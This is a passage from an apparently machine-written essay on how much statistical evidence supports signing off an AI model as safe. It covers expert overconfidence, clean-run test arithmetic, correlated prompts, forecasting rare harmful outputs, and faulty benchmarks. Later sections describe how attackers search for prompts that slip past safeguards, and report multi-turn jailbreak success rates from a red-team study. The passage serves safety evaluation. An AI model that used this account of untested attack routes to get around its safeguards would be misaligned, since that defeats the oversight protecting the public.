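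The way "inconclusive" answers are counted can make an expert look more accurate. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) criticised a study of handwriting examiners that reported 3.1% false positives. The study had included inconclusive answers in the total, in effect counting them as correct, and leaving them out raises the rate to 3.6%. A reviewer of AI models who often writes "no conclusion possible" could likewise have a very low error rate while giving little help to the person who signs off.

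A group's average error rate can also be low even when a few members judge poorly. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), 173 volunteer examiners had false positive rates of 0.7% when comparing bullets and 0.9% when comparing cartridge cases, but a small number of them made most of the errors. M's signer would therefore want the record of her own reviewer, which is harder to get than the profession's.

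### People who state odds

Examiners say "match" or "no match", but a signer may have to put a number on how sure she is. Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have studied how well people do this. *Overconfidence*, a textbook chapter by Plous, describes a well-known set of experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977). They asked people which of two causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, killed more Americans, and what the odds were that their answer was right. In a later run, they first gave participants a twenty-minute lecture on what odds mean.

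| Stated odds | Share that should be right | Share that was right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | Close to 75% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.99% to 99.9999% | 85% to 90% |
| 50 to 1 or more, after the lecture | At least 98% | About 80% |
| 1,000 to 1, after the lecture | 99.9% | About 83% |

When people raised their stated odds of being right at least a hundredfold, from 100:1 to 10,000:1 or more, their actual odds only doubled or tripled.

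The participants also believed the odds they stated. When the experimenters offered real bets on answers with stated odds of at least 50 to 1, 13 of 19 people accepted. Those 13 were wrong on 12% of these answers, and all of them would have lost money if the experimenters had collected.

People do no better when they estimate a range. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed studies in which people gave a range they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but did so 20 to 50% of the time. Their later review, which Plous summarises, covered nearly 15,000 such judgments and found an average of 32%.

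More information can make people more overconfident. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and students a case study in four parts and asked the same questions after each part. After the first, they got 26% of the answers right and were 33% confident on average. Their confidence kept rising with each part while their accuracy hardly changed, and by the end more than 90% of them were overconfident. The material was thin, and the participants weren't deciding whether to release anything. But someone who has just read 300 pages about M should wonder how much of her confidence comes from the test results and how much from having read so much.

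She also can't simply trust whichever adviser sounds most confident. Plous and Philip Zimbardo asked 3,500 magazine readers which superpower had taken each of ten military or political actions. The average score was 4.9, about what guessing would produce, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.08. Many studies of eyewitnesses have found a similarly weak link.

### Physicists, regulators and AI experts

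Professionals show the same tendency in their own fields. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared physicists' published measurements with later, more accurate values and found that the stated margins of error had often been too small. In 1941, for example, the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 16 kilometres per second higher, four times the stated margin.

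According to Plous, NASA officially estimated that the space shuttle would fail catastrophically once in 100,000 launches. Challenger exploded on the programme's twenty-fifth mission. At the official rate, the chance of losing a shuttle in 25 launches would have been about 1 in 4,000. At a rate of 1 in 100, it would have been about 22%, or nearly 900 times as high, so the accident was strong evidence for the higher rate over the official one. But we remember NASA's estimate because of the accident, and we can't work out how often official estimates fail from a handful of famous disasters.

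Downing and colleagues (2017), in the medical journal *JAMA*, followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of nearly 12 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one significant safety problem: a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind, or a safety announcement from the agency. The first problem typically came to light about four years after approval. Problems were more common among drugs that the agency had approved close to its deadline.

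The agency weighs benefits against risks and expects to learn more once millions of people take a drug, so the 32% isn't the share of approvals that were wrong. Manufacturers withdrew only three of the 222 drugs (1.4%), which is closer to that share, though a risk that led only to a warning might also have changed the original decision if the agency had known about it. The statement "this drug has no serious undiscovered risk" would have been wrong far more often than "this drug should be on sale". M's safety claim is more like the first statement, because it is a claim that a gap doesn't exist.

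The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. These forecasts are about the whole field, not one model, and a high benchmark score doesn't mean that a model can help with an attack. But a reviewer who expects too little of M will be too quick to believe that it can't help an attacker, and may give it tests that are too easy to reveal that it can.

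### Are the questions unfair?

Some psychologists have argued that the experiments exaggerate overconfidence because of how researchers pick the questions. *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) argues that people are good judges of their own knowledge as long as the questions are a fair sample of some familiar class, called the reference class.

Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is bigger and doesn't know their populations. She may look for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top division. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that, among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with the team was the bigger one in 91% of such pairs. If she has learned this from experience, she will be 91% confident when she uses the clue, and she will be right 91% of the time if the pairs are chosen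 at random. But if a quiz-setter who likes surprises favours pairs where the clue fails, she will be right less often, even though her estimate of the clue's reliability is correct.

Lichtenstein and colleagues had already noticed the danger, and gave the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Plous reports that people are often underconfident when they get more than about 80% of answers right.

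I expect this objection explains a good part of the overconfidence in quizzes, but it is weakest at the high levels of confidence that M's signer needs. Gigerenzer and colleagues say that people are 100% confident when they think they can remember or deduce the answer without using a clue. Memory sometimes fails, so the theory itself predicts some overconfidence in the answers people are surest of. Overconfidence also occurs outside quizzes. Plous cites experiments in which participants made more than 10,000 everyday predictions about what they and other people would do, and overconfidence was roughly 10 to 15%.

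The objection also raises another problem for M's signer. Someone who wants to misuse M can act like a malicious quiz-setter, trying thousands of requests and keeping only the ones that get past the safeguards. Even if M refuses 99.9% of a fair sample of dangerous requests, he may attack with requests like those in the remaining 0.1%.

### When extreme confidence is justified

Extreme confidence can still be justified. If a lottery sells 10 million tickets and draws one winner, the owner of a single ticket can be 99.99999% confident that it will lose. She passes Yudkowsky's test because she could say the same of every ticket and be wrong only once. She knows how the draw works and can count the outcomes, but nobody can count the ways around M's safeguards like this.

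Independent checks can also justify great confidence without a long record. A commenter on *The dangers of zero and one*, a LessWrong forum post, argued that one could be at least 99.99% sure that 1,159 is prime, if it is, by writing and testing a program, looking the number up in a table and doing a separate mathematical test by hand. If the program has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the table less than 1 in 100, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is below 1 in 100,000. The commenter admitted they had not checked the number, which is not prime because it equals 19 × 61.

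The argument is still sound, since any of the three checks would have caught this. It works because the checks have almost nothing in common and each has a known, very low failure rate. Two exercises by M's red team would meet neither condition, because the same team would run both and it has a 32% chance of missing a real gap.

### Why weather forecasters do well

Weather forecasters have the most encouraging record. In data that Plous presents, their predictions of rain match the outcomes almost perfectly, while physicians are far too sure that their patients have pneumonia. Like the forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence, and all three groups get regular feedback.

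It isn't clear that feedback cures overconfidence. For forecasts of quantities such as tomorrow's high temperature, Lichtenstein and colleagues could not tell whether forecasters did well because of training, experience, special instructions or the kind of quantity they were predicting. A few studies did find that people become somewhat better calibrated with practice.

Experience without feedback seems to help much less. In the 2011 fingerprint study, 85% of examiners ruled out at least one true match, though 65% said they knew of no such mistake in their own work since training. The examiners' median experience was ten years, and those with more experience were not measurably more accurate. In real cases nobody can check an examiner's conclusion against a known answer, so an examiner can make the same mistake for years without hearing about it.

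M's signer is more like the examiners than the forecasters. She gives only a few verdicts a year, and each new model may behave differently from the last. She will probably never find out if she wrongly refuses a model, and if she wrongly approves one, the gap may stay hidden for years or for good. In the earlier illustration, only 1 false claim in 50 led to an attack within the year, so a signer could easily work for a decade without an attack even if all her approvals were wrong.

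She could, however, get feedback on smaller questions. Before each red-team exercise, she could write down how likely the team is to get dangerous help out of the model, then learn within weeks whether it did. Colleagues could also include models with deliberately broken safeguards among those she reviews, as the fingerprint researchers included pairs that did not match. According to Plous, a reliable test of calibration takes hundreds of judgments, so a few dozen trials would only show whether her 80% forecasts were badly off. She would still know very little about her 99.99%, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made one such forecast a day would be wrong only about once every 27 years.

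### What the record implies for one sign-off

M's approval belongs to several of these classes at once, so no single record directly gives the probability that M's claim is false. The approval is a verdict after a long formal process, like a death sentence (4.1% wrong). It is also a regulator-style decision to let a product onto the market (1.4% withdrawn), an expert's judgment that something passes (0.2% for declared fingerprint matches), and a statement at odds of about 10,000 to 1 (10 to 15% wrong). A developer who wants to release M and a critic can each pick the class that best supports their case.

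There's no neutral way to choose a class, but some similarities matter more than others. The error rate seems to depend on whether the judges learn of their mistakes, whether someone is choosing the cases to deceive them, which mistake they fear more, and how many separate checks each verdict gets. A signer should look for a class that resembles her own situation in these respects, whatever the industry. M's case is worse than most of the classes above on feedback and deception.

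Any such rate is also an average over easy and hard cases. The safety claim about M is probably more reliable than average if M is a slightly smaller version of a model that has been in wide use for a year behind the same safeguards, and probably less reliable if M is the first model that can plan a laboratory experiment.

The signer can adjust for such differences, but she mustn't count the same evidence twice. Suppose she decides that sign-offs like hers go wrong about as often as death sentences. That gives odds of about 23 to 1, which already reflect the evidence behind a typical verdict in that class. Only evidence beyond that can justify higher odds. To reach 9,999 to 1, it would need a likelihood ratio of more than 400, which would take something like a lottery's known mechanism or the commenter's unrelated checks. A strong feeling that this case is different isn't enough, since the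 people in the odds experiments had that feeling too.

All of these error rates are at least ten times higher than the 1 in 10,000 that 99.99% confidence allows. So a signer's word alone is very weak evidence that she has reached that level, though I don't think these rates prove that no signer can.

M's signer may not need 99.99% confidence, though, because that figure assumes a false claim always leads to harm. If only 1 false claim in 50 leads to an attack, 99.5% confidence in the claim is enough to keep the risk to 1 in 10,000. The fingerprint examiners' declared matches were correct more often than that, while verdicts in American capital trials were correct considerably less often. But the 1 in 50 is also an estimate, and the people who make it have had even less feedback than she has.

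## What a clean run of tests can show

M's signer can use the developer's test results as well as judgment. Suppose the developer sent M 30,000 dangerous requests and the safeguards stopped every one. She wants to know how often the safeguards could still fail.

If they fail on a share p of such requests, one test comes out clean with probability 1 − p. If the tests are also independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more likely, n tests in a row come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean run of 30,000 would be almost impossible. At 1 in 10,000, it would happen about 5% of the time, so statisticians call 1 in 10,000 the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. To find how many clean tests a given limit takes, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

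n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is about −p. The upper limit after n clean tests is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact count is 29,956 tests. If the signer wants 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, 0.001 replaces 0.05 and the count rises to about 69,000. If one test in the run fails, reaching 95% confidence in the same limit takes about 47,400 tests.

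The 95% here means that if M's failure rate were above 1 in 10,000, M would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. It is not the probability that the claim is true. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that the two have "radically different meanings", though people make decisions with both. To calculate the probability that M's failure rate is low enough, the signer also has to say what she believed about that rate before the tests.

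### An even chance of another clean run

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, began with an observer who knows nothing about a program and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, her probability of seeing at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. The result for separate requests is practically the same. After 30,000 clean requests, M has an even chance of getting through the next 30,000 without a failure, about a 9% chance of getting through the next 300,000, and about a 1% chance of getting through the next 3 million.

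This agrees with the rule of three, though it sounds much worse. The observer is 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and her average estimate of it is about 1 in 30,000.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic. They also worked out what an observer would have to believe beforehand for 1,000 failure-free hours to convince her that a program had a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, she has to put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

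The same arithmetic applies to the signer's own record. To show with 95% confidence that she is wrong less than once in 10,000 verdicts, she would need about 30,000 verdicts without an error. Littlewood and Strigini give a less demanding formula for a method that has never failed. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes. If her first 50 verdicts were all correct, she could be 98% confident in the next one. She would need 9,998 correct verdicts to be 99.99% confident. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this formula optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters.

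### Aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software exactly at that limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, which is 1.14 million years on one test computer or 114 years on 10,000. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

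In *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet, assuming the true rate equals the human one. Kalra and Paddock found testing much more practical for injuries and crashes, which are common enough that a few million miles without any would be sufficient.

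A system that rarely has to act is also easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check a one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. A developer can also test M quickly, sending it 30,000 requests in a short time, but M will receive requests constantly once it is released.

When Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they wrote that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. The doubts were now about other things, such as whether the test equipment was sound and whether each answer was judged correctly. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and they thought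 it absurd to apply a single limit to everything from a few lines of code in a nuclear plant to air traffic control.

Their 1993 article also suggests designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. For M, one such mechanism might be screening orders for dangerous biological materials, which would still work if M's filters failed.

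### Counting what the signer already believes

A signer who has good reasons to trust M before testing should need fewer tests. But Bayes' rule requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone has such detailed beliefs. If she picks a convenient curve for these probabilities, it may contain assumptions she can't justify, and after a run with no failures, the answer depends heavily on those assumptions.

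Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, asks her for much less. She might say only that she is 90% confident that M's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Infinitely many curves fit that statement, and the method picks the one that leaves her with the least confidence after the tests. Zhao and colleagues proved what this worst case looks like. When there are no failures, all of the 90% sits at exactly 1 in 100,000, and the other 10% sits just above the limit she cares about, here 1 in 10,000. A model that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to catch, because a much worse one would probably have failed a test. Her odds after n clean tests are then

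starting odds × (0.99999 / 0.9999)ⁿ

The table gives the number of clean tests she needs before she can be confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence beforehand in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Tests for 95% | Tests for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 | 76,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 | 64,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 52,300 |

If she starts out 90% confident rather than 50%, she needs three quarters fewer tests to reach 95% confidence, but only a third fewer to reach 99.9%. Starting at 50%, she needs slightly more tests than the rule of three requires.

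Running fewer tests is justified only if the starting figure is sound. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar past systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. They have in mind parts that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as a simple monitor that stops a driverless car. If M's filters are trained models, nobody can verify them that way. A signer who starts at 90% when she should have started at 50% excuses the developer from more than 24,000 tests, and the experiments on stated odds suggest that this mistake is easy to make.

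### When tests resemble each other

So far I have assumed the tests are independent, but test-writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few. Suppose M's 30,000 prompts are 300 basic requests with 100 versions of each, and results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.1. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, if one version gets past the safeguards, each other version of that request has about a 10% chance of doing so too.

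A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation. Here that is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 30,000 prompts are equivalent to roughly 2,750 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 900, eleven times the limit the developer would claim. To lower it much further, the developer needs new kinds of request, because at this correlation even a million versions of each of the 300 basic requests would be equivalent to no more than 3,000 independent prompts.

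Some AI researchers do allow for such groups. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, derives its test cases from 76 source tasks. It calculates margins of error by repeatedly drawing 76 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and taking every case that belongs to each task drawn. This works when some cases fail, but in a clean run every draw is also clean, so the method would give a margin of error of zero. A clean run also has no failures from which to measure correlation, so M's signer has to get the 0.1 from older models or from judgment.

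Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a driverless car that makes a series of mistakes when conditions suddenly change. They added doubts about whether test results are independent to conservative Bayesian inference and found that, unless the assessor is confident enough at the start, a long clean run will eventually lower her confidence.

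In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, an assessor should trust a system more after seeing a few failures than after seeing none. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a good system fails independently, on average once in 100,000 tests, while a bad one fails only in long, rare bursts. After 100,000 tests, the good system has a 37% chance of a clean record. The bad system is almost certain to have a clean record, because its bursts are so rare that the tests probably missed them. After enough tests, the bad system is therefore more likely than the good one to have a clean record.

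### From one request to a year of use

The signer's limit on risk covers a whole year, while the tests measure failures per request. Butler and Finelli connect them with the same rule that turns a total hazard into a probability. Over N requests with a failure rate of p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − e^(−Np)

Suppose people send M a million dangerous requests in its first year. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. If M received one billion a day, the dangerous requests would be only 1 in 365,000 of its queries. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, M would give about 100 dangerous answers that year, and the chance of at least one would be practically 100%.

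Most dangerous answers will not lead to an attack. If 1 in 1,000 does, the chance of an attack within the year is about 10%, far above the permitted 1 in 10,000. To meet the limit, M's failure rate would have to be 1 in 10 million, which would take about 30 million clean tests to show. If every dangerous answer led to an attack, showing that M meets the limit would take 30 billion clean tests. The developer's 30,000 tests fall far short in both cases. The 1 in 1,000 figure is also a guess about attackers, which testing M cannot check.

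Aviation partly closes this gap by building confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might number only about a thousand. Those tests can't support confidence in the whole life of an aircraft type, but regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are flying. Safe operation during that period then supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

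M's developer could likewise release it to 1% of users first. However, an observer who starts from ignorance and has seen no failures so far has only an even chance of seeing none in the same amount of further use. The aviation argument works because how the software was designed and checked already gives some confidence that it has no serious fault. Aircraft failures are also hard to miss, whereas someone who gets dangerous help from M has good reason not to report it.

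*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. If M's developer repairs a filter after the first stage, the repair may introduce a new gap, so the earlier test results no longer fully apply.

Some of the evidence from clean tests may still count after a system moves to a new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to a driverless car that makes such a move. In its worked example, 200 clean tests in the new setting alone give a confidence of 84%. Adding 1,000 clean tests from the old setting raises it to about 90%, and more tests there would not raise it further. That limit depends on what the assessor believed beforehand.

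### Attackers do not choose at random

All these calculations also assume that the test requests are a fair sample of the ones M will receive. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody could calculate it for one environment from tests in another. Engineers can test a bridge under a heavier load than it will ever carry, and then trust it with a normal one. Software can't be tested this way, because it fails under specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress.

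Like the malicious quiz-setter, people who want to misuse M will look for those combinations. Even someone who tries requests at random has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and he can automate the attempts. Once he finds a wording that works, he can reuse it and share it. M may then fail on nearly every request of that kind, and the 30,000 clean tests give no upper limit on how often this happens.

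The developer can also search for failures, but the rule of three doesn't apply to the results. Their value depends on how likely the search is to miss a real gap, as with the red team's two weeks. Jones and colleagues add that a search can mislead by turning up failures too rare to matter in practice, or by missing common ones because the developer looked in the wrong place.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

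Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tried to get more information out of each test. A model's answers vary, so a query it refuses once may still draw a dangerous answer on the thousandth try. They estimate the probability that a query produces the dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording a pass or a fail. They can do this by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular dangerous answer.

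They then look at how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, the worst of 100,000 will have 10%, and the worst of a million about 32%. A tester who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have reported a clean run.

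Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect this pattern. Jones and colleagues rescale the probabilities so that the pattern becomes a straight line, fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set, and extend it. The closest earlier work they knew of, by Wu and Hilton in 2024, forecast only the chance of a specific output one token long (a word or part of a word).

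To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and gave them to several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities were tiny. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error, because they make a developer feel safe. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

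Most of these tests used the probability of one specific answer, but a real attacker would accept any useful answer. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method is most useful to M's signer as a warning. If the developer's 30,000 tests are all clean but the highest elicitation probabilities climb steeply with the number of queries, she should expect failures after release. A reassuring forecast deserves less trust. The forecast line depends on just ten queries, and the test set may be too small to show how the most extreme queries behave. Jones and colleagues extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude. They expect it to hold much further, but going from 1,000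 tests to a billion queries would require extending it by six orders of magnitude.

They also assume that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. They suggest measuring elicitation probabilities again on real traffic after release, so that the developer can see whether users' queries have changed and correct the forecast before the first failure.

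## Where errors enter an evaluation pipeline

The statistics of a clean run treat every recorded result as correct. But somebody had to decide which attacks to worry about, write the requests, set up the tests and judge M's answers. A mistake at any of these steps can leave an unsafe model with a clean record. M's evaluation pipeline is the whole sequence, from the description of the threat to the report the signer reads.

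| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat description | Knowledge of attackers and what they lack | A list of the kinds of help M must not give |
| Choice of tasks | The list of threats | Test questions, with a rule for marking each answer |
| Elicitation (drawing out M's full ability) | M and the test questions | Prompts, tools and settings meant to get M's best performance |
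| Test run | M, set up in this way | Transcripts of what M did |
| Grading | The transcripts | A mark for each attempt |
| Aggregation | The marks | A verdict on each kind of help |
| Report | The verdicts and the reasons for them | The document the signer reads |

The pipeline needs both ability tests, which measure what M can do with its safeguards off, and safeguard tests, which measure how often M's filters stop dangerous requests. A fault that lowers every score makes M look less capable, and therefore safer, on ability tests, but more dangerous on safeguard tests.

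### From a threat to a measurement

If nobody writes a threat down, nobody tests for it, and M's results look the same whether or not M could help someone carry it out. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Methods for anticipating misuse are also immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on the prompts and tools around it. Nobody seems to have measured how often a threat description misses the threat that matters, and doing so would require a complete list of threats for comparison.

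Testers must also turn each listed threat into something they can score. Written questions about biology are easy to mark, but an attacker has to do physical work in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that companies' biology tests are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests provide little information either way. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its precautions, because the danger was plausible. It suggested that settling the question would probably require studies of people doing physical work.

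The largest public study of this kind is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The rest could also use the leading models of the day, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

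Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). On that result alone, the models didn't help. But for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiply a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the success rate, made no difference, or more than doubled it.

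The trial was too small to settle this because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's main result, that the models gave no significant benefit, should only slightly raise a signer's confidence that they gave no help. If the models gave no help, a trial judged at the usual 5% threshold would find no significant benefit about 95% of the time. If they doubled the odds, this trial would still have found none 64% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, so a signer who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should end up only about 60% sure that the models gave no help.

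Hong and colleagues also left out some of an attacker's work, such as obtaining materials and joining the steps into one project, so a real attempt would be harder than their tasks. But the models in the trial are more than a year old, and the researchers warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. M's signer can't treat the trial as a measurement of M, but she can use it as a warning that a good score on written questions may be weak evidence of how much a model helps in a laboratory, and that even a careful experiment can be inconclusive.

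### Faulty tasks

The best evidence on faulty test items comes from coding and mathematics tests. These tests measure general ability rather than danger, but they show how common faults are even in questions that experts have checked.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and passes if its repair to the code satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI built the set in 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later review of 138 problems in the set that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. OpenAI chose problems that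 looked suspicious, so the other 362 are probably better, but even if they were all perfect, about 16% of the set would be faulty.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post based on an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

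Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, so the old version probably understated that ability.

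When a test of dangerous ability underestimates what a model can do, a dangerous model can pass. Suppose, for illustration, that M's developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 80% on a biology test, but the answer key is wrong for 30% of the questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score 70% and pass as safe.

Models can also score too well because they have trained on the answers. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some SWE-bench Verified problems. On an ability test, this makes a model look more dangerous than it is. On a safeguard test, it can make an unsafe model look safe, because the model may refuse the well-known dangerous requests it trained on but answer new ones.

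### Getting the model's best performance

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't know how to draw it out. In the second case, a more patient attacker may get help the testers never saw. In the biology trial, 40% of the participants with AI models never uploaded an image for analysis, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the others. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more skill than participants gained from the trial and the four-hour course before it.

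Single questions are a particularly weak way to test safeguards. Cisco, which sells security products, sent 15 commercial models about 30,000 single prompts and also attacked them in 1,456 longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives some of the success rates:

| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
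| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Amazon's Nova Micro did better in the longer conversations, so a signer can't multiply the single-prompt figure by a standard factor. When the testers switched on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, the success rate of longer attacks fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco found no such difference between settings in any public benchmark or model documentation it reviewed. The study tested models without additional outside protection, and its attacks covered subjects as mild as specialised advice, so the percentages don't carry over to M's safeguards against mass killing. Still, a developer who tests M with 30,000 single requests hasn't tested it against the longer attacks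 that many attackers use.

Anthropic made the same criticism in a November 2026 paper on safety evaluations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes its warning that a model which handles a first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example in which a user plans a romance scam while pretending to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan.

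Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. Replaying an old conversation doesn't work well, because the exchange stops making sense if the recorded user says "that one" after the model under test has asked a different question. But the simulated user can be a poor attacker, and a model that resists it may give in to a better one. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) therefore treats the simulated user as part of the measurement system, so testers must check it before relying on its conversations.

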